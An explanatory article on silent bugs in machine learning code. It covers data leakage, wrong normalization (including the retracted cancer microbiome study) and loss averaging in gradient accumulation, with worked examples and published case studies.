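# Silent bugs in machine learning experiments and the skepticism that debugging them teaches

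## What a silent bug is and why machine learning code hides it

A silent bug is an error that makes a program compute the wrong thing without a crash, a hang or an error message. Any software can have silent bugs, but they matter more in machine learning, where a program learns its rules from examples and researchers judge the outcome mostly by a single number. An experiment with a silent bug in any of the steps that produce that number still runs to the end and gives a believable result. This raises the questions of how researchers learn to distrust a good result and whether they will keep doing so once AI systems write and debug the code.

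### A small experiment

Iris, a common practice dataset, describes 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. For each flower, it gives four measurements (the length and width of the sepals and petals) and a label, the species name. The task is to build a classifier, a program that takes a new flower's measurements and names its species.

The researcher first sets aside half the flowers, 25 of each species, as a test set. The researcher uses these 75 flowers only to measure how well the finished model predicts, not to train it. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and for each flower it gives three probabilities, one per species.

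Training uses a measure of how wrong those probabilities are, called the loss. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct species. A model that gives each species one third has a loss of ln 3, about 1.10. If it gives the correct species 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The training program averages the loss over the 75 training flowers, calculates which direction to move each adjustable number to lower that average, moves each one a small step in that direction, and repeats this many times.

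Suppose the model then names 72 of the 75 test flowers correctly, an accuracy of 96%. That number means little without a comparison. Guessing would get 33%, called the chance level, because the three species are equally common. A more demanding comparison is with a baseline, a simpler or older method that the new one has to beat, such as a rule that looks only at petal length. If the rule gets 69 flowers right, or 92%, the researcher reports an improvement of four percentage points, based on a difference of three flowers.

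### What counts as silent

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) defines a silent bug as one that makes a model compute or behave wrongly without an obvious symptom such as a crash, a hang or an error message. The researchers looked for such bugs in Keras, a simplified interface to TensorFlow, which is a framework (a shared code library) for building models.

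The researchers started with all 1,168 closed reports on TensorFlow's public issue tracker that were labeled both as bugs and as related to Keras. Three of them read every report independently and voted for those that described a real bug that others could reproduce, that did not stop the program, and that had a fix. Fifty-seven reports got all three votes. After discussion, the reviewers added 26 of the reports with two votes, then removed six (three duplicates, two user mistakes and one case on which they never reached a consensus). That left 77 silent bugs, which they sorted by effect.

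| Effect of the bug | Share of the 77 | A reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% | The average loss came out wrong when the last group of examples was smaller than the rest |
| Wrong parameter setting | 20.8% | A user set the size of the training steps to zero and the model went on changing |
| Wrong displayed message | 19.5% | A progress bar printed hundreds of thousands of "=" signs |
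| Wrong save or reload | 13.0% | A model's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after a save and reload |
| Wrong resulting shape | 7.8% | Keras gave the wrong dimensions for the output of a user's own layer |
| Performance degradation | 5.2% | Repeated calls to one function filled the memory and ran many times slower than before |
| Wrong resulting structure | 3.9% | A model ended up with duplicate layers |

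Some of these are only a nuisance, but the save-and-reload case is more serious. The user had trained a tiny two-class classifier until its loss reached zero, saved it, loaded it straight back and measured it again on the same four examples. The accuracy was now 50%, which is chance level. No error had appeared, so the user found the problem only because they happened to check.

The figure of 77 out of 1,168 probably understates how common silent bugs are, because the sample includes only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and got fixed, and silent bugs are presumably the ones that people notice least. Other counts support this. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks, of which 24.3% gave incorrect results without a crash. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used a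 language model to apply the patterns of old bug reports to similar functions, and found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, another very popular framework. About three quarters of them had been there for more than three years.

Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 103 TensorFlow users, of whom 72.8% considered silent bugs more of a problem than ordinary ones. The share who said they had encountered a given kind of silent bug ranged from 28% to 55%. The researchers recruited respondents by writing to 4,187 addresses and posting on Reddit, so people already bothered by silent bugs may well be overrepresented. The low figures are hard to interpret because some respondents may have had these bugs without noticing. One said of wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

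### Why nothing crashes

Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla, gave the classic statement of the problem in his essay *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019). He notes that ordinary code usually stops with an error when someone breaks it, for example with a missing key or two lists of unequal length. But in code that trains a neural network, a model that chains together many layers of simple formulas, every line can be valid and the whole can still be put together wrongly. He considers a programmer who gets an error message lucky, because "most of the time it will train but silently work a bit worse."

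Machine learning code hides bugs partly because nobody knows the right output in advance. To test a program that sorts a list, one compares its output with the correct order, but there is no known correct score to compare the flower classifier's 96% with. A correct program might have reached 99%, or only 91%. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) make the same point in *Practical Methodology*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*. They write that if a network gets 5% of its test examples wrong on a new task, there is no straightforward way to tell whether that is the expected behavior. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is a way to determine the correct output. Zhang and colleagues divide the silent bugs of deep learning libraries into nine kinds and conclude that eight have no general oracle, so someone has to work out the right answer case by case.

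Machine learning code also hides bugs because of how it stores data. Nearly everything in a machine learning program is an array, a grid of numbers, and an operation on arrays will generally run as long as their shapes fit together, so a column of 75 labels fits a table of 75 flowers whatever order the labels are in.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) found a real case of this in timm, a widely used library of image models. Its GCViT model cuts each image into windows and gives each window a copy of a summary of the whole image. With two images, A and B, of two windows each, the windows lie in memory in the order A, A, B, B, so the summaries have to be in that order too. The code instead repeated the whole list of summaries, which gives A, B, A, B. There are still four summaries for four windows, so the shapes fit and the code runs without an error. But A's second window gets B's summary, and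 B's first window gets A's.

As a result, the model's output for an image depended on which other images were in the same batch (the group of examples a model processes together). The loss and accuracy curves could not have revealed this. When Gwardys ran images alone and then in a batch of four, the output scores, whose average size was 0.21, differed by up to 0.01. In a comparable model without the bug, the difference was at most one ten-millionth.

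He also deliberately put 17 kinds of silent bug into 103 working models and tested several ways of catching them. The simplest, running one training step and checking that it finished with a finite loss, caught 3% of the bugs. The figure is low partly because he chose errors that let a program run, but it does show that running without a crash is weak evidence that a program is correct.

Then there is the training itself, which partly makes up for mistakes. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give an example that is easy to follow through. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, the bias. Training should change a bias *b* by the rule

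*b* ← *b* − α*g*

where *g* is the gradient, meaning how fast the loss rises as *b* rises, and α is the step size. Suppose the programmer leaves out the gradient and writes *b* ← *b* − α. Every bias now sinks by the same amount at every step, whatever the data look like. With α = 0.01 it has fallen by 10 after a thousand steps. No reasonable method would do this. Yet the weights still train properly, and depending on the inputs they may be able to adapt to the sinking biases, so that the model's output looks normal. (In the last layer of a typical classifier the sinking even cancels out. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the classes' scores, and all the scores sink together.)

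Bugs like this are common enough that *Sparse autoencoder*, Ng's lecture notes for a Stanford course, warns students about them. A program that trains only some of the layers because of an off-by-one error, or that omits the biases, can still learn something that looks "surprisingly reasonable", though it performs worse than a correct version.

Karpathy describes a stranger case. Programmers often add mirror images of their pictures to the training data for variety. If a label says which side something is on, it has to change along with the picture, and this is easy to forget. Even with the unchanged labels, the network can work pretty well, because it can learn to recognize the mirror images and reverse its answers for them.

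Wen and colleagues, who check the training of large language models at Amazon, point out that a falling loss shows that the model is fitting the data it receives, but not whether these are the right data with the right labels. In September and October 2026, they tested five recent models on three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of which were silent.

### What a bug does to the score

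Karpathy's "a bit worse" describes many silent bugs, but others can leave the result unchanged or make the score better than it should be. In one of his examples of an inflated score, a model that should predict the next item in a sequence receives that item in its input because of an off-by-one error.

In *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how often each of these happens. They used a tool to make 1,308 faulty copies of two standard classifiers from the scikit-learn library: a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) and a simpler statistical method (logistic regression). Each copy had one small change to one line, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. They ran every copy on nine datasets, including Iris.

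| What happened | Neural network (5,184 runs) | Logistic regression (6,588 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty line never ran | 39.3% | 51.5% |
| The line ran and the accuracy stayed the same | 25.3% | 25.1% |
| The program raised an error or never finished | 26.5% | 18.4% |
| The program finished with a different accuracy | 9.0% | 5.1% |

Leotta and colleagues sum this up by saying that about two thirds of the bugs are silent, by which they mean that the bugs did not affect the results, at least on those data. Tambon and colleagues use the word for bugs that give a wrong answer without any sign of it, and those are in the last row of the table.

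Whether a bug is harmless also depends on the dataset. One faulty copy of logistic regression had an inverted condition, so it ran some lines meant for a different solver. This changed nothing on the five simplest datasets. On Iris, the faulty copy classified two fewer of the 75 test flowers correctly. But on a dataset of people sorted into eight weight classes, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points. Thirteen of the 1,308 copies behaved roughly like this, losing a lot of accuracy on one dataset and almost none on the other eight. Two of the thirteen passed scikit-learn's own tests.

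The last row of the table covers 799 runs, and accuracy went up in 112 of them, about one in seven. For the neural network, at least, the gains were slight. It would be wrong to apply that proportion to real experiments, because Leotta and colleagues damaged only the learning algorithm, and there are few ways that damaging a working algorithm can improve it. They did not change the code that loads the data, attaches the labels or computes the score, where a mistake can raise a score to 100%. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville rank bugs in the evaluation among the most devastating because they can convince a researcher that a system works when it does not.

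A bug that only lowers scores can also make a result look better than it is, if the bug is in the baseline. Suppose the petal-length rule would have got 72 flowers right, but a bug in its code made it get three of them wrong. Then the new classifier's four-point improvement comes entirely from the bug.

Four kinds of error can produce a wrong but believable score in a machine learning experiment. Data leakage gives the model information during training that it would not have when making real predictions. Wrong normalization means rescaling the data with the wrong numbers or dividing the total loss by the wrong count. Labels can be attached to the wrong examples. Finally, the code that computes the score can be faulty, so the score is wrong even if the model is fine.

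## Data leakage

In the flower experiment, the 75 test flowers stand in for flowers that nobody has measured yet. The model's accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new flowers only if training went exactly as it would have without them. Data leakage breaks this condition and usually makes the test score too high. Every line of the program may be correct on its own. Often the mistake is that two steps come in the wrong order, or that the program keeps a column it should have dropped.

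### How the answer gets in

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorts the leaks in published research into eight types in three groups.

One group covers every failure to keep training data and test data apart. The crudest is to have no test set and measure the model on its training data. A subtler coding mistake is to duplicate records from a rare class before splitting the data. Suppose a researcher has records of 950 healthy people and 50 sick ones, and the program balances the classes by repeating the sick people's records so that each appears 19 times. If it then splits the data into halves, practically every sick person in the test set is also in the training set. The model can do well on the test by memorizing those 50 people, without learning anything general about the disease. The program should split the data first and repeat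 records only in the training half.

Sometimes a dataset contains duplicates from the start. *In the AI science boom, beware* (Moseley, 2024) describes a reexamination of published methods for predicting which metabolic pathways a molecule belongs to. Moseley's group found that more than 1,700 of the 6,648 entries in the standard dataset appeared more than once. After they removed the duplicates, the F score (a measure similar to accuracy) fell from 0.94 to 0.82. Moseley adds that the inflated score could discourage other researchers, because their methods would look worse than the published ones even if they were better.

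Another kind of leakage comes from features that stand in for the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from health records, using as one feature whether the patient took drugs for it. The typical coding mistake is to remove the label column from a table and use all the other columns as features. A careful split does not help, because the drug column also reveals the answer in the test set. The score would drop only once doctors used the model on new patients, who have no diagnosis yet and so no prescription.

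Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this group further, because deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject. The answer also depends on the model's purpose. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI for kidney disease, describes many models that detect the disease from laboratory values that help define it. Such a model can be useful for automatic classification, but its high score is not evidence that it can predict the disease early.

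In the remaining group, the test set comes from a different population than the one the researcher makes claims about. The usual coding mistake is to split a table's rows at random when several rows belong to the same patient. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a study of tissue samples that was meant to predict gene mutations in new patients, but had data from the same patients in both the training set and the test set. With dated records, a random split can train a model on data from 2015 and test it on data from 2010.

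They also count biased samples as leakage, such as the one in an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The model in that study did not get any information it should not have had, but the test was easier than the real task, so this is leakage only in a wide sense. Even in more ordinary cases, whether something counts as leakage can depend on what is claimed for the model. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* that if a model is meant for a new site, training it on any data from the test site is a leak. The same split can be fine for a model that will stay at the sites it came from.

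### A high score from random numbers

The documentation page scikit-learn's *common pitfalls* has a small program that gets a good score out of pure noise. It creates 200 rows with 10,000 features each, all random numbers, and gives every row a label of 0 or 1, also at random. No feature has anything to do with the label, so any model should get about 50% of new rows right. The program then does three things:

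1. It picks the 25 features that differ most between the two classes, using all 200 rows.
2. It splits the rows into 150 for training and 50 for testing.
3. It trains a classifier on the 25 features and measures it on the test rows.

The accuracy is 76%, or 38 of the 50 test rows.

A rough calculation explains this. Each class has about 100 rows, and the random numbers have a standard deviation of 1. For any one feature, the difference between the two class averages is due only to chance and has a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. The program keeps the 25 features with the largest differences out of 10,000, which is one in 400. One in 400 draws from a normal distribution lies more than about three standard deviations from the mean, so the class averages of each chosen feature differ by more than 0.4.

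That difference exists across all 200 rows, including the 50 that later become the test set. Since the split is random, the test rows show the same difference on average as the training rows. If the classifier learns that a feature is higher in class 1, this will probably hold in the test set too, because the labels of the test rows helped to select that feature. One such feature would classify just under 60% of the rows correctly, and 25 of them together do much better.

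The correct version splits the rows first and then picks the best 25 features using only the 150 training rows. These features again differ between the classes in the training rows by luck. But the program didn't use the test rows to choose the features, so the expected difference in those rows is zero, and the accuracy is 50%.

With more features and fewer rows, more features appear predictive by chance. *Solution for Exercise 01*, from a course by the French research institute Inria, uses 100 rows and 100,000 random features and keeps the best ten. If the program chooses them using all the data, the accuracy is 94% in cross-validation, a procedure that divides the data into several parts and uses each part once as the test set. Cross-validation doesn't prevent the leak because the program chose the features before splitting the data. When the program chooses them using only the training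 part, the accuracy is 46% in cross-validation and 52% on a single test set.

The same mistake has produced prominent results. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a 2017 article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people that had 254 citations. A reanalysis without the leak in feature selection found no predictive power, and the article has since been retracted. Because the error lies in the order of a few lines of code, a program can look for it. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes one that does.

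### The civil war papers

Several political science papers had reported that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression. These models were mostly random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and related methods such as AdaBoost. Kapoor and Narayanan (2021), in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, checked these claims by reading the code. They started with 124 papers published since 2016, of which 15 predicted civil war and used separate training and test data. Twelve of the 15 came with complete code and data. Four of the twelve had errors, all of them leaks, and these four were the only ones of the twelve that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in the field's top ten journals.

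Three of the papers measure success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen war case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen peace case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Accuracy would be misleading because wars begin so rarely. In one paper's test set, 19 of 896 cases were the start of a war, so a model that always predicted peace would have been 98% accurate.

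| Paper and measure | Best complex model: reported | Corrected | Best logistic regression: reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), AUC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang (2019), AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (2019), accuracy | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

Muchlinski and colleagues made their error in handling missing data. Over 95% of the values in their test set were missing, which their paper does not mention, and 70 of the 90 features had no values there at all. They filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the rest of the data. They ran it on the training and test data together and included the label, war or peace, among the columns it used. For a test case labeled "peace", the program could therefore fill in values that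 went with peace in the training data, and the model could then more or less recover the label from those values.

Kapoor and Narayanan show this for the random forest's most important feature, the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. In the original data, war and peace cases overlap heavily. Among the values the program filled in, they are completely separate, with the peace cases bunched in a narrow range. A random forest can learn that values in this range indicate peace. Logistic regression has only one weight per feature, so it can learn that war becomes more or less likely as this share rises, but not that values in one narrow range indicate peace.

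They also isolated the effect in a simulation. They generated 2,000 cases with a single feature, whose average was one standard deviation higher for war than for peace. The best possible rule for such data is right about 69% of the time. They then deleted between 0% and 95% of the values and filled the gaps using Muchlinski and colleagues' method. Test accuracy rose as they deleted more data.

Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, reused a dataset in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values, about 17% of the total. Because this happened before they split the data, even a careful split could not remove the leak. Kapoor and Narayanan went back to the original dataset and filled in the missing values in the training and test data separately. Colaresi and Mahmood's model then did slightly worse than logistic regression, and the lead of Wang's models shrank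 from 0.14 to 0.01.

Kaufman and colleagues, who studied civil war only as a side topic, used every column except the label as a feature. Some of those columns were other researchers' records of the same civil wars, so they stood in for the answer. Without them, AdaBoost was 97.4% accurate, slightly less than the 97.5% of a rule that predicts whatever happened in the country the year before. The paper had used a much weaker baseline, a rule that always predicts peace, which is 86.1% accurate.

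Readers could not have found any of the four errors from the text of the papers. Rerunning the code would not have revealed them either, because it gave much the same results as before. Two earlier published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues' paper, one of them by Wang, missed the leak, and it remains in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply.

The match between the leaks and the claims is striking, but it is weaker evidence than four separate cases would be, because three of the papers trace back to the same team's method of filling gaps in the data. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran almost none of the papers in which they had found no error, so some of the other eight may have undetected leaks. The corrected figures for Muchlinski and colleagues are too rough to show which model is better, since they rest on 19 wars and on test data that are still mostly estimates.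 Still, these papers no longer give any good reason to prefer the complex models.

Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this pattern is general. Leakage can add complicated patterns to the data, which flexible models pick up more easily than simple ones, so a field with many leaks would tend to overrate complex models. They also argue that an AUC well over 0.9 should have raised doubts by itself, because predictions about society have rarely been that good.

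### How common leakage is

In a 2022 survey, Kapoor and Narayanan compiled 20 articles that had reported leakage in a total of 329 papers across 17 fields. They have continued the list on a Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which had 41 articles and 648 affected papers in 30 fields when they last updated it in May 2024.

These are counts of known cases, so they do not give the share of all research that has leaks. Some of the listed reviews give a share for their own sample, but these shares vary widely. One review found problems in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, and another in 156 of 171 legal prediction papers. The list includes only articles that found errors, which probably makes leakage look more common than it is. But most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code, which would have turned up nothing in the civil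 war case.

Newer surveys also find high rates of leakage. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) reviewed the studies behind a meta-analysis of whether brain scans can predict who will benefit from treatment for depression. At least 20 of the brain-scan studies (45%) and 5 of the studies that used clinical data (38%) described procedures consistent with leakage. As in the random-number example, these studies picked out variables that differed between patients who improved and patients who did not, then used those variables to predict the same patients' outcomes.

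The meta-analysis measured performance by an odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive prediction among patients who improved divided by the odds among those who did not. Without the suspect studies, the average ratio fell from about 12.5 to 7.5 for brain scans and from about 5 to 3.7 for clinical data (converted from the logarithms in the article). Brain scans still predicted better than clinical data, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.04).

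*Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 95 papers that try to detect schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Leakage affected 61 of them. It came from the split between training and test data in 41 papers and from feature selection in 34, with 14 papers having both problems. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for papers with leakage and 86% for those without. The two groups may differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

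By contrast, the recent review *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rates 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. But these ratings are based on how the papers describe their data handling, and the review warns that incomplete descriptions can hide subtler leaks. Such a review can detect a leaky procedure only if the paper describes it, so a low-risk rating doesn't establish that the code is free of leaks.

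Large language models pose a further problem because their training data include much of the public internet, which may contain the test questions. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found data leakage in 57% of the papers it considered on the use of language models in security research. To measure the effect, the researchers trained a model on three datasets of vulnerable code and deliberately added part of the test set to the training data. Adding a fifth of the test set raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they added more.

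### How much a leak changes the score

Rosenblatt and colleagues deliberately added leaks to working experiments and compared the results with those from clean versions. They used four large collections of brain scans of young people to predict age, performance on a reasoning puzzle and attention problems. They measured success mainly by the correlation between predicted and true values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The table shows the results for one of the collections, which has about 400 to 600 participants.

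| Leak | Age (0.80 without a leak) | Reasoning (0.30) | Attention problems (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing features on all the data | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Repeating 20% of the participants | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Splitting families between training and test data | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Correcting for scanner site on all the data | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Removing the influence of other variables on all the data | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

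Some leaks hardly matter, and one lowers the score. That leak occurred when the researchers removed the influence of background variables from all participants' scans together before making predictions. Rosenblatt and colleagues warn that such a leak can make a real effect look smaller than it is. The other three collections gave similar results.

The size of the effect depended heavily on how well the scans could predict the outcome without leakage. Age is easy to predict from these scans, and no leak changed that score by more than 0.04. The model without leakage had almost no ability to predict attention problems, yet choosing features on all the data produced a correlation of 0.48, which would look like a respectable finding. An unexpectedly good result on a hard problem is therefore more suspicious than the same score on an easy one.

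The effect of leakage also depended on the data. The largest collection, with almost 8,000 children, suffered least from leaky feature selection, presumably because chance correlations are weaker in a large sample. Splitting families between the training and test data did little harm, partly because most participants had no relatives in the data. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used only twins, splitting them raised the correlation by 0.04 for age and by 0.02 for the other two measures. The effect of a single leak was more erratic in small samples. With 100 participants from the largest collection, splitting families changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400, the change was between −0.12 and +0.13.

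Leakage can also change a model without changing its score much. Splitting families between the training and test sets barely affected the scores, but it noticeably changed the model's weights for different brain connections. A researcher who used those weights to explain how the brain works could therefore draw different conclusions.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effects of four types of leakage on 2,047 datasets from many areas. Leaks through selection again inflated scores the most, and leaks through estimation inflated them the least.

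## Wrong normalization of data and of the training loss

In the leakage experiments of Rosenblatt and colleagues, correcting brain scans for differences between scanner sites, a kind of normalization, barely changed the scores. Normalization can do far more harm when a program rescales the data or divides the loss by the wrong amount. In a prominent cancer study, the normalized data revealed the type of tumor even where the original data were all zeros. In software for training language models, an incorrect division of the loss went unfixed for about three years after someone first noticed it.

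### Microbes in tumors

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova et al., *Nature*, 2020) looked for traces of microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of genetic data from patients with 33 types of cancer. Sequencing machines read genetic material in short fragments called reads. The researchers took the reads that did not match the human genome, compared them with a database of microbial genomes, and counted how many belonged to each genus. They then trained classifiers on the normalized counts, for example to tell one type of cancer from all the others. Most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate, and the paper suggested diagnosing cancer from microbial DNA in the blood.

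High accuracy is easy to reach here because any one type of cancer is rare among the samples. *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) points out that on the most strictly filtered data, only five of the 33 classifiers were significantly more accurate than a model with no information.

The samples came from many hospitals and several sequencing centers, whose equipment and methods differed. Biologists call the resulting differences in the data batch effects. To remove them, Poore and colleagues normalized the counts in two steps:

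1. A program called Voom turned the counts into logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so Voom first adds a small amount to every count. This means that even a microbe with no reads gets a nonzero value.
2. A method called supervised normalization estimated how much of each value was due to technical differences, such as the sequencing center, and subtracted that amount. The user also names a biological difference that the method should preserve.

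An update to the blog post *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023) explains that the researchers named the type of sample (tumor, normal tissue or blood) as the difference to preserve. If they had named cancer type instead, the program would have used the answer to adjust the data.

Information about the cancer type seems to have entered the normalized data indirectly, through the sequencing centers. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data on ten tumor types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, came only from the University of North Carolina. Suppose a microbe has no reads in any sample, and every sample has the value 3.0 after the first step. If the program wrongly estimates that one center's values are 0.1 too high, it changes all of that center's samples to 2.9. If the center handled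 only certain tumor types, a value of 2.9 now reveals that a sample is one of those types.

This can only be part of the explanation, because the center alone would not distinguish adrenocortical cancer from the other nine types. But the program also corrected for other technical variables, and a combination of them could narrow down the cancer type further.

The blog post shows a more direct version of the effect with simulated data. It generates 200 samples in four batches and assigns them to two made-up diseases that do not differ in their microbes. It then normalizes the data, specifying disease as the difference to preserve. This adds no obvious artificial signal when the diseases are unrelated to the batches, but when some batches have more of one disease, the normalized samples cluster by disease.

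### One virus before and after normalization

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, compared the counts before and after normalization. Their clearest example is Hepandensovirus, a genus of crustacean viruses. On the most strictly filtered data, it was the most important feature in the adrenocortical cancer classifier.

Before normalization, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads from this virus, and one sample had two. All 79 adrenocortical tumors had none, so the virus could not help recognize this cancer. After normalization, 71 of the 79 had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A classifier can therefore label any sample with a value of 3.078874655 or less as adrenocortical cancer, which finds 90% of the adrenocortical tumors and wrongly flags only 0.4% of the other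 samples.

In an early reply to their critics, Poore and colleagues argued that a difference of 0.006 in the normalized values for this virus was not significant. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer answered that the classifiers can build a rule from small differences.

Other microbes show the same pattern. For example, none of the 906 head and neck samples had any reads from the genus Mulikevirus, but after normalization, the normal tissue samples had lower values for it than nearly all of the tumors.

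To find out how well a classifier could do with these artificial differences alone, Gihawi and colleagues made a table of 12,803 tumors and 66 microbes in which every count was zero. No classifier can learn anything from such a table. They then replaced the zeros with the values that the normalization had assigned to them and ran Poore and colleagues' code on the result. The median classifier recognized 94% of the tumors of its type and rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the classifier did at least as well as the published one.

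This is strong evidence, because any information in the new table must have come from the normalization. But it does not show where the mistake is, and Gihawi and colleagues write that they do not know precisely what went wrong. Aaron Thomason suggests an explanation in a comment on the news site Retraction Watch: the study's own code marked 191 microbes for removal before normalization because they had too few reads, but 58 of them, including Hepandensovirus, stayed in. He thinks this probably distorted Voom's calculations. If he is right, the normalization went wrong at least partly because of an ordinary bookkeeping error.

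### Human DNA counted as bacterial

Gihawi and colleagues also found a separate error in the counts. The first filter let through millions of human reads. The microbe database did not include the human genome, but some of its unfinished bacterial genomes contained stretches of human DNA labeled as bacterial, so human reads that matched these stretches were counted as bacterial. In one bladder tumor, Poore and colleagues had counted 327,985 reads from the bacterium Streptococcus. Gihawi and colleagues found one Streptococcus read when they used a database with only complete bacterial genomes and the human genome.

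This error made counts too high, so it cannot explain why microbes with a count of zero became useful to the classifiers. Correcting the counts would not have fixed the normalization either.

### The defense and the retraction

Many of the original researchers defended their findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They stress that the cancer type was never an input to the normalization. They also trained classifiers on samples from one sequencing center at a time, once with the raw counts and once with the normalized values. Both versions performed equally well and relied on similar microbes, so the researchers concluded that the normalization had not biased the data.

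They also dispute the other error. They found human DNA in only about 1% of the genomes in their database, and the classifiers did just as well without the affected microbes. They attribute their critics' much lower counts to a more complete human reference genome that did not exist when they did the original study.

The comparison within centers shows that the raw counts differ between cancer types. But it is a poor test for the suspected error, because within one center a correction for the center shifts every sample by the same amount and so cannot separate one tumor type from the others. It also doesn't explain how classifiers could succeed on a table that originally contained only zeros. The raw counts may differ for reasons other than the cancer, because samples from the same sequencing center still came from different hospitals and different parts of the body, as the blog post notes.

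Sepich-Poore and colleagues also scrambled the labels and found that performance dropped, as it should. But scrambling breaks the labels' link to an artificial signal as well as to a real one, so this control could not distinguish between them.

*Nature* retracted the paper on June 26, 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, expert reviewers confirmed that some of the findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. By then the paper had 610 citations and had been key to founding the company Micronoma.

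According to Gihawi and colleagues, more than a dozen later studies had reused the data. Several used the normalized values to predict how long patients would survive. One model of breast cancer survival includes Methanothermus, a microbe that lives in deep-sea hydrothermal vents. Researchers who shared the already processed dataset passed its error on to others, as happened with the filled-in values in the civil war data.

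Researchers still disagree about whether each type of cancer has its own microbes. Some links are solid, and Zhu and colleagues note that human papillomavirus is still the most abundant microbe in cervical cancer samples under stricter methods. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* compares data that the two camps have since cleaned separately. For about 20 of 24 cancer types, one camp's microbial profile was closer to the other camp's profile of the same cancer than to its profiles of other cancers. The article concludes that these signatures are biological, but both camps started from the same samples, so differences between hospitals could produce the same agreement. A recent review, *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, considers the matter unresolved.

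### A batch of text in pieces

Dividing the training loss by the wrong count causes a different problem. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, as in the flower example, and the training program averages these losses over a batch of texts before updating the model's weights.

A large batch may not fit into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), because the program has to store many intermediate results for every text. Gradient accumulation avoids this problem by dividing the batch into pieces, calculating the gradient for one piece at a time, adding up the gradients, and changing the weights only after the last piece. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains that four pieces of eight texts should have the same effect as one batch of 32. (Hugging Face is the company that develops Transformers, a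 widely used library of language models.) *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, however, recommends against gradient accumulation unless several devices each train their own copy of the model.

Adding up gradients works because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Averages need more care. Suppose there are *k* pieces, and call the sum of the token losses in the first piece *L*₁ and its number of tokens *m*₁, and so on. The correct loss is the sum of all token losses divided by the number of all tokens:

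(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₖ) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₖ)

The faulty code averages within each piece and then averages the results:

(*L*₁/*m*₁ + *L*₂/*m*₂ + … + *L*ₖ/*m*ₖ) / *k*

Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2. The token losses add up to 40 + 180 = 220, so the correct loss is 220/100 = 2.2. The faulty code calculates (4 + 2)/2 = 3.0.

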